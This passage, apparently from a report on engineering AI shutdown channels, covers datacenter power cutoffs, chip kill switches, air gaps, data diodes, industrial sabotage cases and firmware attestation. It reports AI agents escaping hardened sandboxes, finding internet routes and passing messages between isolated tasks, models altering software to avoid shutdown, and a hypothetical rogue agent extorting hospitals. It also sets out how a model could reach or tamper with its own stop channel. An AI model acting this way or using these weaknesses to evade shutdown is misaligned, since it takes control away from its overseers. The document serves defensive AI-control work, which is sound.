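Operators have long disliked these buttons because a visitor who mistakes the EPO for a door release, or a slip during maintenance, can stop every customer's equipment in the room. A sudden loss of power can also damage data and hardware, and the restart may take hours. Since Article 645 is optional, some designers follow the code's ordinary wiring rules to avoid installing an EPO. Others put covers over the buttons, require two actions to trigger them, or limit each button to one room.

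This is reasonable from the operator's point of view, because false trips are familiar and have a known cost, and most datacenters will never have an emergency that requires the button. But if a site required people to press two buttons in different places, a broken circuit at either one would disable the stop. Engineers often compromise by fitting three devices and acting when any two agree, which tolerates one false signal and one dead device.

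Isolating a datacenter's power can take hours if the site has no single cutoff. On March 10, 2021, a fire at the French cloud company OVH destroyed one of its datacenters in Strasbourg, SBG2, and damaged another. Data Center Dynamics reported the findings of the Bas-Rhin fire service's investigation into the response in 2022. Firefighters found electrical arcs more than a meter long at the door of the power room. The site had no universal electrical cutoff, and isolating the power took about three hours.

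Isolating the power in Strasbourg took three hours, even though the company wanted it off, nobody opposed the shutdown, the fire service was on site, and everyone could see the emergency. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that its staff can "pull the plug" quickly. It would have to identify every power source, assign someone to each one, and time a complete disconnection in a drill.

### When AI runs the cooling

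A hardwired cutoff also depends on the model having no control over the building's equipment, and AI has been operating some of that equipment for years. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a system that recommended datacenter cooling settings for staff to apply. In 2018 Google let a later version control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes this cloud-based version took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose those that would save the most energy within safety limits. It reduced cooling energy use by about 30% on average.

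Google also published the safeguards. The AI discarded actions it was too uncertain about. The remaining actions were checked against limits set by the datacenter's operators, then checked again in the local control system. If the AI broke a limit or lost contact, the local system took over using ordinary rules. Operators could also switch out of AI control at any time.

These measures suit a system that makes mistakes. The local check is the most useful precedent for a stop channel, because it stood between the AI and the machinery and people had written its limits. But it was software, and Google does not claim in its description that the check would withstand an AI trying to change those limits. This AI was also a specialized optimizer that could only adjust cooling equipment, so the AI itself did not need an emergency stop.

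The practice has since spread. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues report energy savings of 9% and 13% from live experiments at two commercial sites. Meta said in 2024 that a similar method had cut the energy used by supply fans in one of its datacenter regions by 20%. As general-purpose agents take over such work, an assessor will have to check whether the network that carries cooling commands also reaches the breakers, because that would give the model a path to the equipment that should cut its power.

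### The legal obstacles to a forced cut

A company that owns its datacenter can open its own breakers without asking anyone. The difficulty arises when the company refuses or can't act, and the government wants to cut the power instead. Colgan and colleagues, a group led from Brown University, studied that case in October 2026. They place cutting the power on the last rung of a ladder of responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

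| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnecting it and revoking its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
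| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Datacenter operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Forced network disconnection | Network companies | One missed connection is enough to defeat it |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power, or computers abroad |

Their example is deliberately modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented datacenter space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins to extract payments. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on, so rung 3 fails. Officials might disregard legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened civilization, but they probably would not in this case, so the law would matter.

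Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarizes their argument that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Nor do the rules cover the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The realistic route is a court order, which could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. The right building may also be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

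The government has emergency powers over datacenters' electricity, but it created them to prevent blackouts. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the US Energy Department issued six emergency authorizations between May and July for the grid operators PJM and Southwest Power Pool, and that neither had yet needed to use them. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a further order, in October, that allows large customers to be directed to their backup supplies. Such an instruction would not stop a rogue model, because the servers would keep running on the generators. A 2025 Texas law goes further and provides for cutting power to datacenters when the grid is under strain. According to The Spokesman-Review, the state's utility commission has to work out when and how. This law is also meant for electricity shortages, so an official who used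 it to stop a model would be going beyond its purpose.

The legal conclusion is untested, as no US authority has tried to stop an AI system this way. A judge might act within hours if the danger were obvious, but an order to the utility would cut only the grid connection. An effective order would have to go to the datacenter's operator, who has access to the generators, batteries and racks. Colgan and colleagues add that no power cut is likely to work if an agent can move to other machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

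### Switches inside the processor

The blogger haiyuem argues for a switch in the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, because it could stop a dangerous AI program without stopping other work on the same hardware, as a breaker would. Forzani's Princeton University senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), develops one version. Forzani starts from the premise that software safeguards run in the same layer as the model they restrain, where a capable model might get around them.

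In Forzani's design, a trusted monitor outside the chip decides when to act and sends a 64-byte encrypted message. A small circuit on the GPU inspects data on its way to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. When the circuit detects a message, it checks the message against a secret key stored on the chip and checks a counter so that an old message won't work a second time. If both checks succeed, the circuit disables or slows the GPU's computing.

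Forzani wrote the design in a hardware description language, which engineers use to specify chips, and tested it on two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched its state correctly. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds at one gigahertz. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

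The thesis also describes an attempt to hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences, which the GPU could decode only by running a language model. This was less successful because statistical analysis could pick out the sentences and the decoding looked different from normal work. This method would also make the stop depend on the kind of computation it is supposed to interrupt.

Nobody has yet shown the switch working in a manufactured chip, in a large commercial GPU or across the thousands of GPUs that serve a major model. The design assumes that the monitor is trustworthy, so it does not address how to protect the trigger. It is also not fail-safe, because a GPU that never receives the message keeps computing. Even if the model cannot tamper with the circuit, an assessor would need to examine every machine that handles the message on its way to the chip.

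*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that run only with a valid authorization, much like the chips Nitzberg suggested, which need a fresh message every minute. Many small security circuits on each chip would check for the authorization. The proposal is mainly meant to address stolen or diverted chips, but it would also let several parties share control so that none could authorize a chip alone. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, instead examines limiting a chip's performance on AI work. Malek considers software controls insufficient because models have already altered software to avoid being shut down.

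NVIDIA, the largest supplier of AI chips, argues against building kill switches into chips because they create single points of failure that attackers could exploit. The company has a commercial interest in selling chips without them, but the objection is sound because anyone who obtained the keys to such a switch could disable hospitals' computers as easily as those running a rogue model. A contactor in a locked room can also fail or be misused, but each one affects only one building.

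## Air gaps, one-way links and how they have been crossed

A contactor in a locked room works only if someone can get to it. If a developer wants to give the stop order from another building, or have a computer give it, the stop channel needs its own machines, and the model may be able to reach them over a network. The obvious remedy is an air gap, which means that no network connects the two systems.

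An air gap separates two particular systems, and calling a datacenter "air-gapped" leaves unclear which two. The gap could separate the model from the internet, the model from the stop channel, or the stop channel from the internet, and a developer can have one of these without the others. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" for AI services, which need connections to be useful. A gap between the model and the internet makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere, but may leave the model and the stop channel on the same side of the gap. The stop channel's independence depends mainly on the gap between it and the model. A gap between the stop channel and the internet also helps, because a model with internet access could otherwise reach the channel that way.

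### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

In the directed graph used earlier, an air gap removes the arrows that stand for network links. An intruder can no longer connect at any hour, try something, see the result and try again. The arrows that remain stand mostly for things that people carry:

| What still crosses | Why it exists | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Staff move logs, backups and settings | Who may plug in a drive, and where it has been |
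| Updates | The channel's software has faults to fix | Whether the model could have altered the file before it arrived |
| Maintenance laptops | Technicians program and test controllers | Whether the laptop ever joins another network |
| Contractors | Some repairs need outside specialists | What equipment they bring or connect |
| Forgotten links | Someone needed a connection once | Whether anyone has traced the cables recently |

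Crossings of this kind are much rarer than network messages. If staff update a stop channel monthly and a contractor services it quarterly, there are 16 planned crossings a year, and someone could inspect each one. Forgotten links are more dangerous because nobody inspects connections that are missing from the drawing.

Even a slow path across the air gap can let the AI system affect the shutdown channel. An agent that wants to block a shutdown can prepare weeks before the emergency, and a harmful change has to reach the channel only once. The air gap also makes the channel harder to maintain, since security fixes have to cross it too. Each fix that staff install creates another opportunity for interference, but skipping fixes leaves old flaws in place. A contactor without software avoids this tradeoff because it has no software to fix.

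### Keeping secrets in and keeping influence out

A stop channel holds few secrets worth stealing, so its owner worries mainly about influence getting in. Most writing about air gaps is instead about protecting secrets, as when a government isolates a network of classified files to prevent leaks.

Computer scientists separated the goals of secrecy and integrity in the 1970s. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised a model for protecting military secrets, in which users may not read files above their clearance or write secret material into files below it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect data from corruption. A less trusted program may not write to a more trusted one, and a more trusted program may not read from a less trusted one. For a stop channel, the AI is the less trusted program, so the channel should refuse the AI's commands and avoid reading files that the AI can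 change.

The trip can follow both of Biba's rules, but the trigger breaks the rule against reading less trusted data because it has to watch the model. Secrecy matters little here, except for passwords and signing keys. If the model learns the key that authenticates a command to restore power, it could forge that command.

### How a data diode works

A data diode is a link whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers that run physical equipment, also uses the name unidirectional gateway. In a typical design, a single optical fiber connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so no software command can reverse the link.

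A firewall permits or blocks traffic according to rules, and those rules can be wrong or change. Security Magazine describes firewalls and similar controls as labor-intensive and error-prone, and notes that defense and intelligence agencies have used data diodes for decades. An assessor can check a diode's direction by inspecting the hardware, much as they could with a hardwired stop button.

When one computer sends a file to another, the receiver normally acknowledges each part, and the sender repeats whatever went missing. A diode blocks the acknowledgments, so software on the sending side has to accept the file, convert it into a one-way stream and often send it more than once, while software on the receiving side reassembles it. If each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is one in a million. If someone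 cuts the fiber, every copy is lost and the sender does not find out.

For a stop channel, the designers can avoid this problem by sending permission to run instead of an order to stop. This applies Nitzberg's suggestion for chips to a breaker. Suppose the channel sends a "continue" message every 10 seconds, and a relay opens the breaker when several messages in a row fail to arrive. A cut fiber then stops the model, and no acknowledgment is necessary. With the same 1% loss rate, the number of missed messages allowed makes a large difference:

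| Missed messages before a trip | Time to stop after the signal ends | Unwanted stops from random losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 30 seconds | About 3 a year |
| 6 | About 1 minute | About 1 in 300,000 years |

The figures come from multiplying the roughly 3.15 million messages sent per year by 0.01³ or 0.01⁶. They exclude transmitter failures, which would stop the model every time.

### Which way the link should point

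Fortiphyd's *Data diode*, a glossary entry from a company that trains industrial security staff, describes the usual arrangement in a plant. The diode carries plant data out to the corporate network and lets nothing back into the secure zone, so engineers at the head office can watch the plant but can't interfere with it. The entry adds that a diode is not always practical where staff need remote access.

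An intelligence agency may point its diode the other way, so that public information can enter a secret network but no secrets can leave. The right direction depends on which system needs protection, and from what.

A shutdown channel, like an industrial plant, needs protection from outside influence, so data on the command link should flow from the channel to the breaker. A developer who copies a plant's data diode could install it in the wrong direction. If the developer treats the model's cluster as the secure zone and installs a diode that only lets data out, staff can watch the model but cannot send a stop order through that link.

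If the diode delivers its messages to a server that the model controls, the model can't send anything back to the channel, but it can ignore a shutdown order. The messages should instead go to a relay or breaker that the server can't command.

Staff also need information about the model, which has to travel the other way. They could install a separate diode that carries data from the cluster to a monitoring room. That diode keeps people in the monitoring room from altering the cluster, but it does not protect the monitoring room from the model. Falsified logs can pass through it, and so could a file that exploits a flaw in the monitoring software.

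The two diodes should therefore not connect to the same computer. If they do, a model could use the data it sends out through one to influence what the computer sends back through the other, and the two one-way links would form a two-way connection. A safer design ends the monitoring link at a screen and starts the command link at a separate console, with an operator between them. Every path from the model to the breaker then runs through the operator, as the earlier definition of an independent trip requires.

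### Davis-Besse and the line behind the firewall

On January 25, 2003, the Slammer computer worm infected servers around the world that ran a Microsoft database program. It also entered a network belonging to Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. Staff there believed a firewall protected the network, according to HITBSecNews' *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003).

The firewall's rules would have blocked the worm, but a consultant who supplied software to the plant's owner had a dedicated line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The NRC (2003) told reactor operators in a notice that the worm came from the consultant's company along this line. It then spread through the corporate network's link to the plant's network.

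The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers could not communicate. The network slowed in the morning, and at 4:50 p.m. operators lost the display that summarizes the reactor's safety conditions. It stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m. they also lost the plant's process computer, for just over six hours. The control and protection functions kept working, and the safety display had an analog backup.

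Staff missed two chances to prevent the infection. In February 2002 the NRC issued an order warning about outside connections that bypassed network protection. The owner's information technology staff handled the order but did not tell the engineers responsible for the plant's computers. The engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before the worm appeared.

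Afterward, the plant put a firewall between its network and the corporate network and began filtering incoming data to the same standard as the corporate firewall. It required staff to document every external connection, installed the missing patch and set up a process for reviewing new patches. The NRC did not require other plants to do the same. CBS News reported that the plant's owner had only recently acknowledged the worm's disruptive effects when the NRC published its advice.

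According to an NRC statement quoted by OODA Loop (2003), regulations require safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication". The protection functions survived the worm, which is consistent with that rule, but this was an easy test. The reactor had been out of service since February 2002, the worm could infect only one kind of database software, and no worm could infect the analog backup. The worm also chose addresses at random rather than targeting the plant. It still found a connection that the plant's engineers had overlooked, so an agent looking for one would probably have found it sooner.

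The operators lost information they would have needed to decide on a shutdown, but they still had the means to shut down. An AI developer could face the same situation if its monitoring failed during an emergency. Its rules should specify in advance whether a loss of monitoring is itself a reason to stop the model.

### Stuxnet and the carried drive

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant's control equipment had no known internet connection, and its operators assumed that this kept outsiders away. But engineers have to program industrial controllers from ordinary computers, and they move files to those computers from elsewhere.

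The security company Symantec published the main technical analysis of Stuxnet in 2010 and updated it in 2011. Its analysts traced about 12,000 infections to five organizations with a presence in Iran. They thought a contractor or an insider might have brought the software into the target site, perhaps unknowingly and possibly on a removable drive. Whatever the route, people with legitimate work at the plant probably carried the software across the air gap.

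Ralph Langner, a German control-system security specialist, concluded in a 2013 analysis that an early version of Stuxnet also targeted the protection system that isolates failing centrifuges from the rest. Operators saw normal readings during the sabotage, so the same compromise disabled a protective function and concealed the need for it. A stop channel would be similarly vulnerable if the same machine ran its logic and reported its condition.

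In June 2010 a small antivirus company in Belarus, VirusBlokAda, found the software while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computer in Iran. The plant's own safety systems had not revealed the attack, and versions of the software had been circulating for years. Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws over the following months, and Siemens, which made the controllers, issued a tool to find and remove the software. Iran's president acknowledged in November 2010 that malicious software had caused problems with some centrifuges.

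Stuxnet's makers put their instructions into the software beforehand, so they did not need a live connection to the controllers, but they did need detailed knowledge of the plant. An AI developer can make such an attack harder by keeping the stop channel's design documents from the model. This protection is unreliable, because many people need those documents to build and maintain the channel. A model that helped design the channel would already have this information.

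### Triton and the safety controllers

In 2017, intruders installed the Triton malware on the controllers of a safety-instrumented system (SIS) at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Of these precedents, the attack is the closest to an AI model interfering with its own stop channel, because the intruders targeted the safety system.

The safety instrumented system had its own controllers, but engineers programmed them from a workstation that intruders could reach through the plant's other networks. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported in December 2017 that the attackers had gained remote access to this workstation. Anyone who controlled it could change the safety logic.

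The controllers also had a physical key switch that was meant to prevent changes to the program when set to "run", but Schneider Electric, the manufacturer, found that someone had left it in the "program" position. That position is convenient for engineers, who otherwise have to walk to the cabinet before each change. Even in the "run" position, the protection relied on the controller's software to read the key's position. A switch that physically disconnects the programming cable would not depend on that software.

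The attack was discovered because it accidentally caused a shutdown. The controllers run the same logic on redundant processors and compare the results. When a check between the processors failed, the controllers went into their safe state and shut down the process. A US indictment of an employee of a Russian government research institute, made public in 2022, describes two emergency shutdowns. People at the plant did not recognize the first, in June 2017, as an attack. Investigators found the software after the second, in August.

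Fail-safe design therefore triggered a shutdown when the intruders made a mistake. This is useful, but it gives little assurance against an intruder who makes no mistake, because engineers designed the comparison to catch random faults. The two months between the shutdowns also show a risk for AI developers. Staff will be tempted to treat an unexplained trip of a stop channel as a nuisance, reset the channel and carry on, even though the trip may be the only visible sign of interference.

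FireEye recommended separating safety instrumented system (SIS) networks from control and business networks, and keeping any workstation that can program an SIS off those networks. It also advised plants to leave the controller's key in the program position only during scheduled changes, and to use a one-way gateway for any application that needs SIS data. All of these measures would suit an AI stop channel, but an assessor would need to check them regularly, since turning the key back to the program position is enough to undo one of them.

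### What ESET counted

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware framework built to cross air gaps, because individual cases can give a misleading picture of how attackers usually do it. A framework is a set of malicious programs that together pass information between an isolated system and the attacker without a network connection. ESET drew on published work by more than 10 organizations and counted 17 frameworks over 15 years, four of which became public in the first half of 2020.

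All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three quarters relied on weaknesses in how Windows handled two kinds of file. Microsoft had fixed more than 10 critical flaws involving one of those file types in the previous decade, so an isolated computer can quickly fall behind on security fixes. Laboratory researchers have shown that heat, sound or radio signals can carry data across an air gap, but ESET found no publicly documented attack that used them.

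ESET advises defenders to prioritize methods that attackers have already used over theoretical ones. For a stop channel, that means controlling drives and laptops before paying for shielded rooms. The advice is sensible when budgets are limited, but it is based on how human spies behave, and a model may have different opportunities. For example, a model that can't carry a USB drive may still write the file that a technician copies onto one.

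About half of the 17 frameworks could only send information out. Once inside, they carried out fixed tasks, and the attacker could not give them new instructions. The other half could also receive commands. But even the outward-only frameworks first had to get their programs onto the isolated machine, so all 17 are evidence that influence can get in. A spy also has to get stolen files back across the gap, which an agent trying to disable a stop channel would not need to do.

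ESET also distinguishes between frameworks that attackers ran entirely remotely and rarer ones that involved no internet-connected computer. The rarer kind appears to have needed a collaborator on site, so a developer that screens its drives but trusts everyone in the building would still be exposed to it.

These counts don't show how often air gaps fail, because they include only attacks that someone discovered and published, and they leave out air gaps that worked. Several frameworks had been active for years before they were discovered. Security companies find much new malware through automatic reports from customers' computers, but isolated networks don't send these reports. ESET had no samples of three of the frameworks and knew of them only through leaked documents. All the frameworks were built for espionage, and ESET mentions sabotage in at least one case, so the record is better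 evidence about stealing information than about disabling equipment. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, says that air gapping provides extra protection but is not a complete solution.

### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company isolates its models during research. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now has no live internet access, and that groups of the company's strongest models continually try to break through the isolation boundaries. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) explains that models in training use a stored copy of the web instead of the live one.

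The isolation has three layers. A sandbox limits what a model may do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates the model's work from the physical machine, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. After the September escape, OpenAI also added blocks in two independent layers.

The July breach showed why several layers were necessary. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another all had access to an internal service that supplied software components. They used it to exchange messages, and it also gave them a route to the internet. Much like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse, the service existed for ordinary maintenance, and the boundary failed there. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its new network controls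 so that compromising one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the agents used for continual testing escaped from hardened virtual machines, discovered new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be separate. These findings make the tests more credible, since tests that never found anything might be too weak. They also show that people who had just carefully rebuilt the system had missed several paths. The tests can't establish that no paths remain, and a more capable model might find one that today's models overlook.

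This is mostly indirect evidence about a shutdown channel. A model that can't reach the internet has fewer ways to copy itself to machines the channel doesn't control, so a local stop is more likely to be complete. The model also can't easily recruit outside help to attack the channel. But the tests OpenAI describes cover the boundary between its models and the internet. Control Room, its central stop system, has to communicate with the clusters that run the models, so no air gap separates it from them. To show whether the models could influence Control Room, OpenAI would have to give its testing agents a different goal, such as keeping a job running after a stop order, and report the results.

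EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, and that it now monitors most uses of them.

The isolation is also temporary. Before release, a model moves from research to internal use by OpenAI's staff. According to 日本時事新聞, it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, a step that OpenAI calls a major change in risk. If those materials include the stop channel's code or discussions among its staff, the model may gain a path to the channel that did not exist during training. An assessor would have to examine the channel again before the move, even if every test of the offline environment had succeeded.

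## Firmware that proves what code it is running

A technician could replace the software in a stop channel after an assessor has examined it. The controller would look the same and might still pass its regular tests, so the assessor needs evidence that it is running the code they examined. Attestation, in which a device sends a verifier a signed report of the code it has loaded, can supply part of that evidence.

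Attestation is especially useful for firmware, a device's built-in software. Firmware usually starts first, so a harmful change to it can affect every program that starts later.

### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore compare two short hashes instead of two large pieces of firmware.

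A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a manufacturer signs the hash of its firmware, a device can confirm that the firmware came from the holder of the manufacturer's key and that nobody has changed it since.

A program performs each of these checks, and an earlier program has to check that program. The chain ends at a root of trust, which nothing else checks. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a standard from an industry consortium, defines it as a component that has to behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". Manufacturers often put its first instructions in read-only memory, which prevents software from altering them but also means that nobody can fix a mistake in them.

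### Recording each stage of startup

When a computer starts, each program loads the next. In measured boot, each program also hashes the next one before running it. Engineers call this hash a measurement. The program sends it to a security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds a set of protected registers. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software can't set these registers directly. It can only ask the chip to update one by this rule:

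new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means the chip joins the two numbers end to end before hashing them. The chip computes each new value from the old one, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

Suppose a stop controller starts in three stages: a bootloader, the operating system kernel, and the stop program, which opens the breaker. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures the stop program. Each measurement updates a register that starts at 0. This example uses a toy hash function in place of the real one to keep the numbers small. The old register value is multiplied by 10, the measurement is added, and the remainder after dividing by 97 becomes the new value.

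| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement with a changed kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Kernel | 58 | 94 | 59 | 95 |
| Stop program | 41 | 11 | 41 | 21 |

Only the kernel has changed, but the final value is 21 instead of 11. Loading the approved kernel and stop program in the wrong order would give 52.

The changed kernel can't erase its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel started. But the kernel measures the stop program, and it could submit a false measurement. With the toy function, submitting 31 instead of 41 would bring the register back to 11 and hide the change. With a secure 384-bit hash function, finding such a number would take around 2³⁸⁴ guesses, which no computer could make. The older TPMs that Osborn and Challener describe used a 160-bit function called SHA-1, which engineers no longer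 consider secure.

Measured boot records what a machine loads but does not prevent it from loading the wrong thing. Secure boot, a related technique, blocks code that lacks a valid signature. This could be dangerous in a stop controller that has to send current to open the breaker, because the controller can't stop the model if its own code is blocked from starting. In the de-energize-to-trip circuits described earlier, the controller holds a contactor closed, so its failure to start cuts the power.

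### How a verifier checks the record

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out a general design for attestation, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. The device under examination is the attester, the verifier evaluates its report, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. For the stop controller, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The verifier sends the controller a fresh random number, called a nonce.
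2. The controller's security chip signs the nonce together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The controller returns the signed reply, a log of its measurements, and a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and confirms that the reply contains its nonce.
5. It applies the update rule to the measurements in the log and confirms that the result matches the signed register value.
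6. It compares each measurement with its reference values, the hashes of approved code.

The log itself needs no special protection. If someone removes or alters an entry, step 5 gives the wrong value.

The nonce prevents the controller from answering with an old report. Without it, a controller altered on Tuesday could pass by sending Monday's report. But the measurement can still be much older than the signature. If the controller last started in January, a reply signed in June describes the code it loaded in January.

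The developer must also decide what to do when a report is wrong or missing. Birkholz and colleagues describe a timer that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh evidence that the device is healthy. A stop channel could adapt this so the contactor stays closed only while valid results about the channel keep arriving. This would be fail-safe, but a broken verifier would also stop the model. A less disruptive option is to alert staff and post someone at a manual cutoff until they find the cause.

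Birkholz and colleagues also suggest that dangerous equipment should accept commands only from devices that have passed attestation. On a breaker, this rule makes sense for the command that restores power. Applying it to the stop command would be a mistake, because the breaker could then refuse to shut down if the verifier failed.

### The duties in NIST SP 800-193

Attestation can reveal altered firmware, but it does not repair it. NIST's standard guidance on doing both is Special Publication 800-193, which it issued in May 2018 as Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018). The guidance is organized around protecting firmware from unauthorized changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them. The public draft, Regenscheid's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2017), sets out the duties in detail:

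| Duty | What the device should do | What it would mean for a stop controller |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | Install only updates with a valid signature, and block unauthorized returns to older versions with known flaws | Being able to deliver an update file is not enough to install new code |
| Detect | Check code and critical settings before using them, with a mechanism that survives an attack on the firmware | A change to stored code comes to light at the next restart |
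| Recover | Restore authentic code and settings, for example from a protected backup | Staff can return the channel to service without replacing its hardware |

A product can make a claim under the guidelines without performing all three duties. In the draft, a "Protected" system may be unable to repair itself, a "Recoverable" one can detect and repair damage, and only a "Resilient" one meets every guideline. A developer buying a stop controller should ask which of these claims the supplier is making.

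The draft counts settings as critical if a machine needs them to start up or recover securely. These may not include the list of people who can give a stop order, or a setting that suspends the channel during maintenance. An intruder could disable the channel by changing either one without touching the code, so the developer would have to measure both and give the verifier their reference values.

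The draft also allows updates that a person authorizes while at the machine, for instance by pressing a dedicated button. Approval through a remote console does not count, because malicious software might imitate it. A developer could require both a valid signature and a button press for every update to a stop controller. No network message could then change the controller's firmware by itself, though someone would have to go to the machine for each update. A dishonest or deceived technician could still press the button.

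Automatic recovery can overwrite the altered firmware that investigators need to examine. According to the draft, reinstalling a vulnerable version may also lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. The stop channel may not work during the repair, so it would be safer to stop the model first, save a copy of the altered firmware, and then restore the controller.

Some requirements in SP 800-193 became weaker between the draft and the final version. The draft required software under the operating system to be incapable of interfering with a root of trust. The final text, as quoted in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification for datacenter chips, requires the root of trust to be "resistant to any tampering" by such software. The ability to start a recovery after detecting corrupted code also changed from a requirement to a recommendation. A compliant controller may be well protected, but compliance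 doesn't establish that a model on the same machine has no path into it.

### Open designs and AI chips

An outside assessor can examine a root of trust more thoroughly if its design is public. Two well-known open designs are OpenTitan and Caliptra. OpenTitan, which the nonprofit lowRISC hosts with support from Google and other companies, began as a design for a separate security chip. Caliptra is a block that manufacturers build into a larger chip. CHIPS Alliance (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as Caliptra's founding companies and lists GPUs among the chips the block is intended for.

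Caliptra is among the first parts of a chip to start. Code in its read-only memory checks the signature on Caliptra's own firmware, measures that firmware and runs it. As the rest of the chip starts, each piece of firmware measures the next and passes the result to Caliptra, which later signs the report. Caliptra runs on its own small processor, physically isolated from the chip's other components.

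In one of Caliptra's two modes, a component such as the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) delivers the Caliptra firmware at startup. The signature check prevents the BMC from substituting its own code, but the BMC could probably keep the chip from starting by delivering nothing. That would do little harm on a chip that runs the model, but it could disable the stop channel if done to the chip that runs it.

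Before its main firmware is running, Caliptra can store only eight measurements. If the chip submits more, the specification requires attestation to stay off until the next full restart. This is sensible because an incomplete report could look valid. It also means a verifier has to treat a missing report as a failure. When the security company NCC Group (2023) reviewed this kind of measurement firmware, one of its goals was likewise to ensure that measurements could not silently disappear.

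Caliptra can also update its firmware without restarting the machine, so it keeps a record of the versions it has run. Suppose one device goes from version A to B to C, while another goes directly from A to C. Both are now running C, and a register that records only the current version is the same on both. A second register accumulates the history. In simplified form, it contains:

- H(H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C) on the first device
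- H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ C) on the second

If engineers later find a serious flaw in B, a verifier can identify the devices that ran it, even those that ran it for only a minute. The history goes back only to the last full restart, so a developer that wants a longer record has to save the reports somewhere else.

Attestation is already available for AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's computing. NVIDIA has supported it on its datacenter GPUs since the H100 generation. Customers mainly use it to protect confidential information. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a company releases the key to an encrypted machine-learning model only after the device that will run the model passes attestation.

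The same kind of report could also support a stop channel. OpenAI's Control Room, for instance, depends on the inference engine running the code OpenAI intended. Much of an inference engine runs as ordinary software on the server, so a report on the GPU's firmware would not show this. The chain of measurements would have to continue through the server's operating system to the engine.

A server also contains many devices that start separately, including GPUs, network cards and the BMC. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large router in which one component collects signed evidence from all the others and sends it to the verifier. A server could do the same, but the combined report would cover only the devices that supplied evidence, so an assessor needs a list of the devices from another source. Regenscheid notes in a draft that a system may have tens or even hundreds of small processors with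 their own firmware.

### What a valid report leaves open

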